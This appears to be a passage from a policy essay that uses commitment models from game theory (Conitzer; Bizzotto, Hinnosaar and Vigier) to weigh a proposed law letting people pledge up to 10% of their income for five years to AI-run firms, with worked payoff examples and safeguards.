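*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer 2016) studies a player who can build a reputation only for actions that others can tell apart, like a security service with some visible guards and some hidden ones. In one example with four possible actions, the player earns 2 if others can't distinguish any of them, 3.5 if they can see which of two pairs the action belongs to, and 6.5 if they can see the exact action. Being able to commit more finely never hurts the player. In randomly generated games, the first small increase in commitment power gave most of the benefit, but Conitzer also constructs games in which anything short of full commitment gives almost none.

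*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) finds that a limited power to commit can hurt the party who has it. In the model, a leader publicly narrows her options, and then she and a follower act at the same time. In an example with two competing firms, the leader can end up with a profit of about 0.081, compared with 0.124 if she had no power to commit.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A woman chooses what training to take while an AI-run firm decides what kind of job to create for her. The table gives her payoff first:

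| | Skilled job | Basic job |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist training | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| General course | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| No training | 1, 0 | 1, 4 |

Without commitment, she would never skip training, because the general course is better for her than skipping, whatever the firm does. The firm knows this, so it creates a skilled job. She therefore takes the specialist training, and each side gets a payoff of 3.

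Suppose the firm makes every applicant sign a binding pledge either to take the general course or not to take it. If an applicant rules out the general course, two outcomes are stable. In one, she specialises and gets the skilled job, as before. In the other, she expects a basic job, for which specialist training would be wasted, so she does best to skip training, and the firm does best to offer an untrained worker a basic job. She then gets 1 and the firm gets 4. If she fears that outcome, she commits to the general course and gets 2, less than she got when she could not commit.

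Conitzer assumes that in such cases the players settle on whichever stable outcome is best for the person who commits. Under that assumption, the person in this example would rule out the general course, specialise, and get her 3. Bizzotto and colleagues allow for the bad outcome as well, which seems safer when the other side is a skilled bargainer. The firm in this example would prefer that outcome.

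Bizzotto and colleagues also show that a leader can avoid the harm if she is free to make no commitment. She can then always get at least the worst result she could have had without the power to commit. In the example, a woman who could refuse both pledges would get her 3. A law that allows firmer promises therefore has to protect the right to sign nothing, and that right does little for her if refusing makes her look like a bad risk. Neither model covers a firm that can commit first and demand that she use her new power.

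### Ten per cent of income for five years

A trial proposal could start from Forethought's suggested cap of about 10% of a person's future resources. The law would let people pledge up to 10% of their income for five years to an AI-run firm, and the pledge would survive bankruptcy. An AI delegate would have to advise them before they pledged, and they could cancel within 60 days, roughly as debtors can after reaffirming a debt.

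The pledge would make some new deals possible. A woman who earns $40,000 a year could pledge $20,000. Suppose a firm can train her for $15,000. With an ordinary $20,000 debt, one in three trainees would go bankrupt before repaying anything, so the firm would expect to collect about $13,300 and would not offer the training. If the pledge survived bankruptcy and only one trainee in ten stopped earning, the firm would expect to collect $18,000 and would offer the training.

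Larger deals would still not be possible. If the man with the rare disease earns $150,000 a year, he could pledge $75,000. The firm would collect that much even from the one in three patients who go bankrupt, which would raise its expected income from about $267,000 to $292,000 per patient. The treatment costs $300,000, so the firm would still turn him away. The pledge would help the woman with the $450,000 offer even less. If she left after five years, the firm would have paid her $225,000 for work she had not done, and it would recover only $20,000 of that from the pledge.

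The cap on her loss would work only if it covered all her pledges together, since ten separate pledges could take her whole income. The government would need a register of pledges that firms had to check. Even with a single pledge at a time, she would pay $160,000 if she kept renewing for 40 years at $4,000 a year. Gordon reports that buyers of settlement payments often buy all of a seller's remaining payments within two years of the first deal, so the law should probably require a gap of several years between pledges.

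Even a small pledge could make profitable a threat that the present law deters. In the earlier blackmail example, the threat cost $40,000 to make and the woman had only $30,000 in savings, so the blackmailer would have lost money. If she could raise another $20,000 by pledging income, he could demand $50,000 and make a profit. Firms should therefore have to provide the training or treatment itself and never cash. That would also prevent cash advances like those Access Funding allegedly used to make sellers feel bound.

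The delegate's advice should be compulsory, and it would be of little use if the firm chose or paid the delegate. North Carolina requires proof that a person selling settlement payments has received independent advice, according to the UNC School of Government's *Chapter 1*, whereas the 19-year-old in New York could waive it. If a delegate advised against a pledge, the firm should have to wait before asking again. Otherwise it could keep rewording the offer, as the Minnesota buyer did. Sixty days to cancel is better than the 14 that EU shoppers get, though the effects of AI persuasion may last longer than 60 days.

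The proposal does worst on the last test. Safe borrowers would have reason to pledge to show they were safe, so firms would come to suspect anyone who refused. A law could forbid firms from penalizing customers who refuse, but an AI agent that prices each customer separately could charge refusers more in ways a regulator would struggle to detect. Limiting where firms can ask for a pledge would be easier. If the law allowed pledges only for training and medical treatment, and banned them in hiring, housing and ordinary shopping, most people would never have to refuse one. But a woman who needed training and wanted to keep her whole income might still find that every firm offering it required a pledge.
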